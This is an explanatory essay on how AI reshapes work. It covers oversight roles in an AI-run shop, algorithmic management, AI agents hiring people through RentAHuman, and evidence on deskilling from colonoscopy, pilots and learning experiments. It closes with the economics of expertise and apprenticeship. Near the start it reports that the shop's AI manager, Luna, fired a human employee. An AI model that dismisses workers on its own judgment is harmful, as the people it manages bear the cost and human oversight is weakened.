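| Handler of exceptions | The baristas | Took sandwiches off the menu when Mona hadn't ordered bread in time |
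| Physical hands | The baristas and shop staff | Prepared the food and looked after the shop |
| Accountable signatory | Andon Labs | Signed the lease and formally employed the shop's workers |

"Human in the loop" could describe anyone in this table. But Andon Labs could have rejected the dismissal, given Luna a different aim or closed the shop, while the baristas had to work around a missing bread order. As the shop workers' employer, the company guaranteed their pay and legal protections so that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgment alone. A business that copied only the software wouldn't provide that security.

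### Algorithmic management

According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs wrote that this was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee, but also called it "a single event". Simpler software had come close years earlier through algorithmic management, in which software does part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, tracking workers or disciplining them. In 2019 The Verge published a letter in which Amazon's lawyer said a warehouse system tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and dismissals. Amazon said supervisors could override the system.

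Uber drivers faced a milder version of this. Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark studied drivers in the United States and found that they had about fifteen seconds to accept a ride and couldn't see the destination first. Drivers were formally free to decline, but they lacked the information to tell a good job from a bad one, and declining too often could count against them.

### AI agents that hire people

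RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks to people and pay them. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, one of the founders describes the business as "turning humans into API's endpoints". An API endpoint is an address where one program can request something from another, so the founder is describing people as components of a software system. Whoever posts a task sets its location, price and required proof, and releases the payment after reviewing the proof. The site now advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

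Far fewer tasks than profiles have been posted. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports 303 public listings and 50,953 applications as of 20 February. People apparently posted most of the listings through the ordinary website. About a third came through an API key or a direct agent connection, but people can use those too, and agents can operate a web page. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded no worker in any of the available places. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as required and sent a screenshot as proof, but was never accepted or paid.

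By the end of May the market was larger, but people still seemed to be doing most of the hiring. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman because its rivals had almost none. More than half were already marked "cancelled". Removing advertisements and other entries that offered no work left 779 tasks, of which 676 were labeled as posted by a human and 72 as posted by an agent or bot. Those 72 came from only twenty displayed names.

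The labels don't show how many agents were hiring, because in February the site had labelled every listing from an API key or agent connection as human. Workers therefore had no reliable way to learn who or what they were working for. Only 48.5% of the tasks required the worker to act in the physical world. About 31% required proof of the worker's identity, and 19% required work, evidence or availability on several occasions.

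Both studies counted advertisements, so neither can show how much work people completed or were paid for. The few accounts from workers are discouraging. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter who tried the site earned nothing. Wilkins, in *Boss Moves*, describes a reporter complaining about an agent's "incessant messages", which it also sent to his work email, and about a job putting up Valentine's Day flyers that turned out to be an AI company's advertising campaign. Agents can hire people, but through 2026 RentAHuman offers little evidence that they do so on a significant scale.

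### The reverse centaur argument

The popular version of the worry about such work comes from the writer Cory Doctorow. Chess players call a person who plays with a computer's help a "centaur", a human head directing a stronger body. Doctorow uses "reverse centaur" for a person who acts as the body while a machine acts as the head. His example is an Amazon delivery driver in a van full of cameras that monitor where the driver looks. Doctorow says the driver is there because the van can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the door.

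Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. People exercise agency when they set ends and direct the means to them, with some understanding of both.
2. A process that uses people as components already has its ends, and gives each person only a task and the information the task needs.
3. Whoever designs the process sets its pace and conditions to suit the output, not the person.
4. So people who become components have less agency, even if their hands do the same work as before.

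The first premise follows from what agency means. The other two are true of the delivery driver and the man on the loading shift, but not of components in general. Andon Labs' staff were part of the process because they supplied Luna with information and approvals, but the company had also set the process's goal. The self-regulating mining teams were also parts of a longwall cycle, but they decided among themselves who did what. The conclusion therefore holds for people whose jobs fit the second and third premises. Doctorow likewise objects to the terms on which employers use the machinery.

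### Ship crews and joint cognitive systems

Edwin Hutchins, who co-wrote *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, later studied navigation aboard a US Navy ship. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he describes how the crew found the ship's position near land. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sighted landmarks and read their bearings. A third recorded the numbers, and a fourth drew a line on the chart for each bearing. The lines crossed at the ship's position. The crew repeated this every few minutes, and no one person did the whole calculation. Hutchins called this distributed cognition, meaning that the thinking took place across several people and their instruments.

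Each sailor was a component, but they shared a telephone circuit, so they heard one another's reports and mistakes. Those in senior positions had also usually done the junior jobs. This helped when the ship lost power on its way into harbour and its gyrocompass failed, so that the crew had to correct every bearing by hand. They tried different ways of sharing the arithmetic, and after about thirty lines on the chart they had settled into an efficient division of labour that nobody had planned.

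Erik Hollnagel and David Woods reached a compatible view by studying industrial accidents and control rooms. They use the term "joint cognitive system" for people and machines that pursue a goal together, and they judge such a system by whether it can stay in control when conditions change. They also argue that putting a machine into one part of the system changes the rest, because the people around it then have different work to do.

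Neither theory fully answers Doctorow. A delivery network can stay in control of its parcels while its drivers control almost nothing, and Hutchins's sailors couldn't choose where the ship went. But the theories do establish that a person can depend on others for part of the work and still be in command. The ship's navigator acted on bearings that others had taken. An airline captain uses an autopilot and takes directions from air traffic control, but can refuse a controller's instruction by answering "unable" and can abandon a landing that looks unsafe.

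### Four questions to ask about a component

The captain and the delivery driver both work inside large technical systems. They differ in whether they can see the whole, change the goal, refuse a task and stop the process:

| | See the whole | Change the goal | Refuse | Stop the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner on the loading shift | No, mainly his own stretch | No | Mostly by staying away | Only by leaving coal unloaded |
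| Sailor taking bearings | Much of it, over the shared circuit | No | Not without disobeying an order | No, but can report a doubtful bearing |
| Airline captain | Most of it | Yes, can divert to another airport | Yes, for safety | Yes, can abandon a landing |
| Doctorow's delivery driver | No | No | At the risk of losing the job | No |
| RentAHuman worker | No, only the listing | No | Yes, by not applying | No, can only drop out |
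| Andon Labs | Yes, through the agent's logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These answers shouldn't be added up. The RentAHuman worker is freer to refuse than the sailor, but she may not know what she is helping to bring about. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that an AI agent on the site usually works for a company or a developer, and the listing needn't name either. Someone who photographs a building for $25 can't tell whether the client is an estate agent or a burglar, so her right to refuse is of limited use.

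People also need to be able to refuse without too much effort. *AI Shifting the Dynamics of Agency* (Korkman and St. Gray, 2026) reports a discussion among researchers who study technology users. One participant felt "empowered to give up my agency" by websites that made declining data collection laborious. Others wanted people to be able to argue with an AI system and overturn its decisions, and the group concluded that this depends more on organisations than on AI. For example, Luna's employees could presumably argue with Luna, but only Andon Labs could overrule it.

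Changing the goal matters because a process can meet its goal and still do harm. Fischer's *Hybrid Human-AI Socio-Technical Environments in the Digital Age* illustrates this with cockpit doors. After the September 2001 attacks, designers worked on keeping intruders out, and airlines fitted reinforced doors that locked from the inside. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The doors worked as intended, but the designers had defined the problem too narrowly. The case also shows why the fourth question has to concern what a person can physically do. The captain had the right to take back control of the aircraft but couldn't get through the door.

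A person's role can change while her title stays the same. Suppose the shop owner's agent does the December clean-up well, and she lets it run on a schedule. In the first year, she set the goal and the agent asked her about the details. By the third year, the agent starts without her, applies the definition of "inactive" from its notes and sends her a list to approve. She can still refuse the list. But to change the goal, she would have to remember that she could once choose the definition, and to stop the process, she would have to know where to find the schedule.

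## Whether people lose skills, or fail to gain them, when AI does the work

Deskilling is losing a skill through disuse. If an AI agent clears out a shop's old customer records every December, the owner may forget how to do it herself. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have been practice. If the owner hires an assistant who has only ever seen the agent do the job, he may never learn which inactive customers are worth keeping.

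Many professionals worry about this. In a survey of US health workers published in June 2026, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills by relying too much on AI, according to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

People can also do worse without AI even if they haven't lost any skill. A doctor who is used to software pointing out anything suspicious may look less carefully when it is off. If she could do as well as ever by concentrating, a reminder might help her more than retraining.

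Other skills disappear because people no longer need them, as most programmers no longer need to read assembly code. Losing a skill reduces a person's agency when she still has a use for it, for instance to check the AI's work or to take over when it fails. Bainbridge's operators had to take over when automation failed, but automation had stopped them practising the skills they needed.

### Measuring unaided ability

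In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) focuses on how a person's unaided ability changes over a period of using AI. Researchers have to measure that ability without the tool both before and after the period, and Fan wants the second measurement to cover what the person still remembers after a delay and whether she can apply it to new problems.

Deskilling lowers a person's unaided performance. Never-skilling is harder to detect because the person may still improve, but by less than they would have without AI. Suppose two trainee bookkeepers each score 40 out of 100 on an unaided test. Three months later, the one who worked with AI scores 55 and the one who worked without it scores 70. If they were otherwise alike, working with AI reduced the first trainee's gain by 15 points. To detect never-skilling, researchers therefore need a comparison group as well as tests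 before and after.

The trainees' daily work can't show this, because the trainee with AI might produce the better accounts. Fan cites data showing a similar pattern on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of what they had retained.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested how well 124 people could put six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked unaided at first, then for twenty minutes in which some could press a button for help, then unaided again. The "AI" was a simulation that always gave the correct position of one object, and each request took a few cents from the participant's bonus. The researchers randomly assigned people to cheaper help, more expensive help or none.

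On average, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group with no help available, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This is what never-skilling would look like on a small scale, though the evidence that cheap help differed from no help is weak (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test). Wu and colleagues also tried to predict people's final unaided performance from their performance in the middle phase. They overestimated those who had asked for help and underestimated those who hadn't. An employer who judged staff by their AI-assisted work could make the same mistake.

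### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the colon and looks for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop colorectal cancer later. The AI systems used in colonoscopy analyse the video as the doctor works and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

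*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that unaided detection fell at four Polish clinics after they began using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such fall at three Norwegian clinics. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both studies.

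| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them | 13: six with more than 1,000 colonoscopies, seven with 100 to 1,000 |
| Procedures analysed | 1,443, all unaided | 5,013, of which 1,739 used AI |
| Comparison | Unaided procedures in the three months before AI arrived and the three months after | The same doctors before using AI, while using it and after giving it up |
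| Outcome | Share of procedures that found an adenoma or cancer | Share that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, as judged by the doctor |
| Unaided detection before and after | 28.4%, then 22.4% | Experienced doctors: 28.3%, then 27.2%. Others: 31.9%, then 36.3% |
| Detection with AI | 25.3% | Experienced doctors: 26.7%. Others: 39.5% |

The Polish clinics were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so once the clinics had AI, their doctors worked some days with it and some without. Budzyń and colleagues analysed the days without it, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each clinic to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the system. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, they found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower than before the clinics had AI (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%).

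The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Workload is one obvious candidate, since the clinics performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so they could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for polyps, so readers can't check whether the doctors were hurrying.

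The second group of patients also included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so Budzyń and colleagues argue that detection should have gone up. But the groups may have differed in other ways that nobody recorded. On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, still below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved before they had AI. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, the doctors may have lost skill that AI only partly made up for, or a heavier workload or different patients may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

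Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find it hard to reconcile a real loss of skill with the study's secondary results. The average number of adenomas found per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance, and the number of advanced adenomas found didn't change. I think the result for advanced adenomas weakens the deskilling explanation less than the workload figures do. Advanced adenomas are usually larger, and doctors who had come to rely on a marker on the screen would probably miss small growths first. In a randomised trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), most of AI's benefit came from finding adenomas under 10 mm.

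It is also doubtful that doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience could lose skill in three months. Osmani suggests they may have changed their habits instead. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise spotting polyps less and pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the colon. That could be worthwhile, but the study has no data on whether the doctors improved at anything else. In their reply to this and other criticism, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work "hypothesis-generating".

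In Norway, each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each of the three phases. AI helped the less experienced doctors only while they had it. Their final unaided rate looks higher than their first, but they saw older patients in the last phase, and the difference almost vanished after adjustment. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed in any phase.

This study also lacked a group that never used AI, and the less experienced doctors were on average 17 months further along by the last phase. If they would normally have improved in that time, their unchanged performance could be a sign of never-skilling. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees stopped improving after about 300 procedures, which makes this less likely. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

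The main difference between the studies is probably when they tested people. The Polish doctors were tested while they still used AI on other days, and the Norwegian doctors after they had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would be closer to lower effort, or a habit of waiting for the AI's marker, than to forgotten skill. One laboratory study found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. But the Norwegian team didn't test unaided work during the AI phase, so nobody knows whether its doctors' unaided performance also fell and then recovered.

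The outcome measures may also have contributed, because the Norwegian one leaves out polyps under 5 mm, where a decline would be easiest to miss. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

The two results also conflict less than their headlines do. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish study's interval ran from 11% to 47% lower. The studies didn't measure identical outcomes, but a fall of 15% or 20% in the odds would be compatible with both.

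A Japanese study that followed doctors for three years found that their unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors can also improve over such a long period. Sánchez's October 2026 review of clinical AI classifies the Polish finding as a "signal", its label for claims that rest on one study or on a design open to other explanations.

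Training with AI may even help new doctors. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists who trained with AI and three who trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided procedures after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also searched for slightly longer, and Orzeszko and colleagues think the system's frequent alerts had taught them to look thoroughly. This is weak evidence against never-skilling, because with three doctors in each group, one or two talented doctors could account for the difference, however many patients they examined.

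### Accountants and airline pilots

The Polish doctors kept practising on days without AI. In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published a study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system continuously for more than a decade. Lenharo reports that when the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a much more plausible case of deskilling than that of the doctors, because the accountants had years in which to forget. The system was ordinary software, so people can lose skills to automation that doesn't use AI. We can't tell from one group of accountants how common such losses are, or how quickly people recover.

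Pilots are a useful comparison because airlines have relied on autopilots for decades. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Even pilots who said they seldom practised could mostly still handle the aircraft and scan the instruments. The pilots had more trouble with mental work, such as tracking their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. Margondai and colleagues treat this as the best-established template for how automation affects skill.

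The aviation evidence is mixed. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues cite other research in which heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual flying. Casner and colleagues had no test of their pilots from before they began using automation, so they could describe *K*₁ but not the change. Still, it would matter for AI layers if automation weakened mental skills more than manual ones. The shop owner is more likely to lose track of which records depend on which, or to stop noticing when a total looks wrong, than to forget how to click Delete.

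### Experiments on learning

Researchers can randomly decide who uses AI to learn something new more easily than they can assign doctors or pilots to ten years without automation. Shen and Tamkin (2026), at Anthropic, gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task with a library (a collection of ready-made code) they didn't know. All could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, the engineers who had the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, Lenharo reports. The assisted group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors, the skill they would need to check an AI's code.

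Some later papers describe the gap in quiz scores as a 17% reduction, but it was 17 percentage points, which means the engineers with AI scored about a quarter lower. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that they also didn't finish significantly faster. On this task, they learned less without saving much time. The quiz came straight after the task, so the experiment can't show whether the engineers without AI would have kept their lead for months.

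Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial, with about a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, some students had a plain version of the AI model GPT-4, some had a version instructed to give hints written by teachers instead of solutions, and some had no AI. All then took an exam without help. Fan summarises the results:

| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Unaided exam score, compared with no AI |
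|---|---|---|
| Plain tutor | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No detectable loss |

The exam results suggest that the plain tutor harmed students' learning, and that the very high practice scores of students using the guided tutor largely reflected the tutor's help. Judged by practice scores alone, both tutors would have seemed to teach students a great deal.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) reports several experiments with 1,222 participants in total. AI improved people's results while they had it but lowered them afterwards. Fan summarizes the reduction as about 0.42 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the usual spread between people). In a reading experiment with 168 people, participants who had used AI solved 76% of the last three problems when they worked without it, compared with 89% in the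 control group.

Those who had used AI were also more likely to skip problems. Adults can't forget how to understand a text within a single session, so much of this looks like reduced effort. After getting answers on demand, they may have found it less worthwhile to work for them. A teacher or manager might still care a great deal about the reduced effort, especially if it became a habit. But the result is ambiguous as a measure of skill, in the same way as the Polish one.

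Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half the laboratories allowed AI and half banned it. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students without AI averaged 56.3%, and those allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later, the gap had narrowed to 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations.

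The second result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). In the first test, students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules, which Contractor and Reyes estimate explains about a fifth of the gain. But nobody broke the rules in the second session, and students who had been allowed AI also wrote somewhat better unaided essays that day. The students hadn't noticed any advantage, as those with and without AI gave almost the same ratings of how much they knew.

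Several differences probably explain the conflict with Shen and Tamkin. The engineers had code to produce, and AI could produce it for them. The undergraduates knew they would be tested and could win money for correct answers, so they had a reason to learn even if AI could write the essay. They also had a fixed amount of time, and those allowed AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Without a fixed time, they might have finished early and left. The tests also differed. Remembering how gene editing works is different from being able to do it, and AI explanations may be better for learning facts than practical skills.

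Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies of AI and learning, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. This is a good reason not to assume that AI harms learning in general, but the studies tested quite different things, including specially designed tutors, so the average could hide harm from a plain chatbot. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. That is some reassurance, but students using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, and a chatbot can do that for them as well as the arithmetic.

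### Who does the thinking

Most researchers in this field think the results are mixed because people learn when they do the thinking themselves and use AI for explanations or feedback, but not when AI does the thinking for them. This fits an older finding in psychology that effortful practice, such as recalling an answer or correcting a mistake, often leads to more durable learning than practice that goes smoothly.

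The experiments fit this explanation well. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, engineers who delegated the coding had the lowest scores, while those who asked the AI to explain its code did better. In Liu's experiment, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Contractor and Reyes read their students' chats and sorted the AI users by how they had used it. Those who had AI do the writing submitted essays rated 1.50 standard deviations above the control group's, but when they wrote unaided a week later, they scored slightly below the control group. Students who had used AI mainly for explanations had a smaller lead at first and kept most of it on the unaided test. However, only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, had relied on it purely to do the work.

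These people chose how to use AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more motivated than those who asked for the answer. They might have learned more even without AI. Fan therefore separates the kind of help researchers assign from the thinking people do with it. Students given only hints can click through them without thinking, and students given a full solution can check every line.

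| Experiment | What the researchers randomised | What they only observed |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | No AI, a plain tutor or a guided tutor | How students used the tutor |
| Shen and Tamkin | AI or no AI | Whether people delegated or asked for explanations |
| Liu and colleagues | AI or no AI | Whether people asked for solutions or hints |
| Contractor and Reyes | Permission to use AI | Whether AI explained, wrote or did both |
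| Wu and colleagues | Whether help was available, and its price | How long people worked alone before asking |

None of the experiments Fan reviews randomised who did the thinking, and it is hard to see how one could do so directly. Researchers can only push people towards one kind of use. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did this with the same AI tool, and the push raised later test scores in four of them. Bastani's guided tutor beat the plain one by 0.18 standard deviations. Written guidance on how to use AI added 0.22 in one experiment, a set sequence of prompts added 0.78 in another, and requiring students to take notes added 0.13 to 0.14 in a third.

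The other two studies leave the explanation unsettled. In one, students learned no more from a tutor designed to support their own reasoning than from ChatGPT. In the other, by Franco and colleagues, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the AI, but their exam scores didn't improve. Students in that experiment who pasted heavily had scored below students without AI. This would usually count as evidence that pasting prevents learning, but if it does, pasting less should have helped. Perhaps the guidance changed behaviour too little to matter, or the students who pasted most would have done badly anyway.

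More effort isn't always better either. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which students who received only reflective questions about their work revised it less often than those who also got direct advice. Beginners may not know how to act on a question such as "Is your argument convincing?" The arrangement that worked best in Fan's review reversed the usual roles by having people practise a skill while the AI judged their attempts and gave advice. In that experiment, which involved 968 adults, people practised responding with empathy and improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the qualities measured.

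In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people who worked alone for longer before asking for help improved more. How often they asked made no difference once Wu and colleagues accounted for this delay and for initial ability. This is again an observed pattern, but if it holds up, someone who wants to keep a skill might do better to attempt each job before turning to AI than to limit how often she uses it.

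Fan proposes studying what happens outside such experiments by linking students' chat records, with their consent, to tests taken without AI before, immediately after and some time after they use it. Effects in ordinary life may be only 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, so the study would need thousands of students. AI companies already have records of millions of conversations, but these don't show what people could do without AI.

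Another gap in the research is the effect of agents. Bastani's students and Contractor and Reyes's undergraduates used chatbots, and someone who uses an agent may do even less of the thinking than the engineers who delegated their code. A shop owner who never knew SQL can't lose that skill, but if an agent sorts through her records for her, she may not gain the understanding of them that she would have gained by doing it herself.

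How much someone learns from finished work may depend on what she already knows. In a study by Autor and colleagues (2026), which Contractor and Reyes cite, patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant and later worked without it. The senior lawyers' unaided work had improved, but the junior lawyers' hadn't.

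## What happens to the value of expertise and to entry-level training

The senior patent lawyers whose unaided work improved after they used AI already knew how to judge a draft. Employers pay well for that kind of knowledge because few people have it, and have long looked for ways to rely on it less.

### Splitting planning from doing

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers use machinery to separate planning work from doing it. Once engineers and office staff make the decisions, an employer can hire lower-paid workers to carry them out. Braverman took this reasoning about labor costs from Charles Babbage, who pointed out in 1832 that dividing a job lets an employer buy only as much skill as each part needs. Suppose a skilled metalworker costs $40 an hour, but only two hours of her eight-hour day require her skill. If the employer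 gives the other six hours to someone paid $15 an hour, the day's work costs $170 instead of $320.

One of Braverman's examples was the numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts metal by following coded instructions. Machinists used to read the drawing, plan the cuts and guide the tool. With the new machines, a programmer in an office could do the planning, and the machinist could be left to load the metal and watch.

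Critics agreed that this happens but doubted that it is the general rule. Managers also buy machines to make work faster or more accurate. Workers resist, and employers who depend on their cooperation often leave them some discretion. New technology also creates skilled jobs, such as the programmer's, which are easy to miss in a history of one declining craft. Even with numerical control, the sociologist Bryn Jones found in the early 1980s that the machinists' part in programming varied between British factories.

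Shoshana Zuboff studied mills and offices as computers arrived. Her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes pulp mill workers who had judged the pulp by touch and smell and now sat in a control room looking at numbers. She saw that the same computers could automate the work, replacing people's effort and skill, or "informate" it, her word for recording a process in such detail that the people running it see things they never could before. Operators then had to learn to infer from data what was happening in a vat they couldn't touch. Zuboff found that managers were often reluctant to encourage this, because well-informed operators threatened their authority.

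An AI agent can automate a job with or without teaching the user about the work. If it tells a shop owner only that it has removed 2,140 customers, it has just automated the job. She learns something about her trade if it also shows her that a dozen customers come back every three or four years.

### When automation raises pay and when it lowers it

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) assumes that some tasks have to stay together, so employers can't divide a job as freely as they could in Braverman's account. For example, most professionals file their own travel expenses, because only the traveller knows why she spent the money.

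They define expertise as the know-how to do a particular task. Workers who have it earn more, and people who lack it can't do the job. In their model, anyone who can do an occupation's harder tasks can also do the easier ones, and each worker must be able to do every task that isn't automated. Automation's effect on a job therefore depends on whether it removes the hard tasks or the easy ones.

Take an invented job, handling damaged returns for a chain of furniture shops. Each case involves three hours of logging goods and arranging refunds, which almost anyone can do, and one hour of judging who caused the damage, which takes years to learn. In the area, 2,000 people could do the logging and 100 of them could also judge the damage. All 100 work for the chain. Suppose that either kind of automation makes cases so much cheaper that the chain handles four times as many:

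| | Before | Software does the logging | Software judges the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of human work per case | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| People who qualify | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Cases per week | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Clerks needed, at 40 hours a week | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Pay per hour | $25 | $40 | $15 |
| Labour cost per case | $100 | $40 | $45 |

If software does the logging, each clerk settles four times as many cases, and the chain can't replace her with someone less qualified, so her pay can rise. If software judges the damage, the chain can hire from a much larger group of people, so pay falls but 200 more people have work.

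The outcome for the experts depends on how many extra cases there are. If the number of cases had only doubled, the chain would need 50 experts, and the other 50 would be competing for those jobs. Autor and Thompson assume that demand rises strongly when a service gets cheaper. They acknowledge that employment in jobs that become more expert could also plausibly fall because demand has been satisfied.

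The main historical example compares two occupations changed by computers. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks lost mostly easy tasks, such as basic record-keeping, and kept the problem-solving. Stock and inventory clerks instead lost their harder tasks, such as computing prices, which left them with counting and stocking.

| | US workers, 1980 | US workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
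|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. To test the idea on 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and identified which tasks had been dropped or added. They rated a task as more expert if its description used words that are rare in everyday English but typical of a particular field, such as plumbing or ornithology. Occupations whose remaining tasks were more expert tended to gain pay and lose workers, relative to the rest of the economy. Separately, occupations that gained tasks gained workers.

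This is a broad pattern over four decades in which much else changed, and word rarity is only a rough guide to skill. But it explains why pay rose in some jobs full of routine work and fell in others, which a count of automated tasks can't. Taxi driving is another job where pay fell. Thompson told MIT Sloan that satellite navigation automated drivers' knowledge of local streets, which led to lower wages and many more drivers.

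An AI layer that does the execution, and leaves people to define the problem and check the result, can have either effect. The shop owner's main difficulty was writing SQL. When an agent writes it, more people can manage a database, and a freelancer who made a living from such queries can't charge as much. An experienced database engineer could already write the query easily. Her expertise lies in asking what "inactive" should mean and noticing that a deletion will also erase the sales history, so her position is closer to the bookkeeper's. This fits the results from Anthropic's coding sessions, where success rates varied more with users' understanding of the task than with whether they worked in software.

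The bookkeeper's case is probably the better match for most professional work, as long as the employer needs the work checked carefully. If a company only wants someone to click Approve, almost anyone can do the job. A company could also do what Braverman expected and have one expert define the problems while cheaper staff review the output. Agents also increasingly test their own work. If they become good at checking, they will have taken over some of the hard tasks as well as the easy ones.

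### How trainees pay for their training

Even if AI makes senior expertise more valuable, someone has to train the next senior staff. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that companies have little reason to pay for general skills, since a rival can hire the trainee afterwards. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, employers deal with this by having juniors earn money for the firm as they learn. A law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review.

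Garicano and Rayo model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. The trainee has no money for lessons and can't make a binding promise to pay later, so she pays by doing work worth more than her wage. If AI does the contract review almost for free, she loses that means of payment. But AI may also make fully trained people more productive, which gives the senior more to teach and the trainee more reason to stay. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes this as a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling. The floor is the level a trainee has to exceed to be more useful than AI alone, and the ceiling is what a fully trained person can produce with AI's help.

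Garicano and Rayo prove that training remains at least as profitable as it was before AI if the ceiling is more than *e* times the floor, where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718. A simplified version of the model shows where this number comes from. Suppose a fully trained person produces 100 a year, and the senior keeps everything the trainee produces during training. The trainee can leave at any time and live on what she already knows, so the senior must always hold back enough knowledge to make finishing worthwhile. If both discount the future at 20% a year, a trainee with *s* years left will stay only if her current output is no more than 100*e*^(−0.2*s*). Over a training period of *T* years, the senior's gain, discounted to the start, is therefore at most

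100*T* × *e*^(−0.2*T*).

This is greatest when *T* is five years. The senior's best plan is to teach the trainee enough at the start to produce 100/*e*, or about 37, and then teach the rest gradually.

If AI alone can produce 30, the plan still works, because a trainee who produces 37 is worth having. If AI can produce 50, the senior has to bring her up to 50 before she is any use, which leaves less to trade for her work:

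| What AI produces alone | Length of training | Senior's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 37 | 5 years | 184 |
| 50 | about 3.5 years | 173 |
| 80 | about 1.1 years | 89 |

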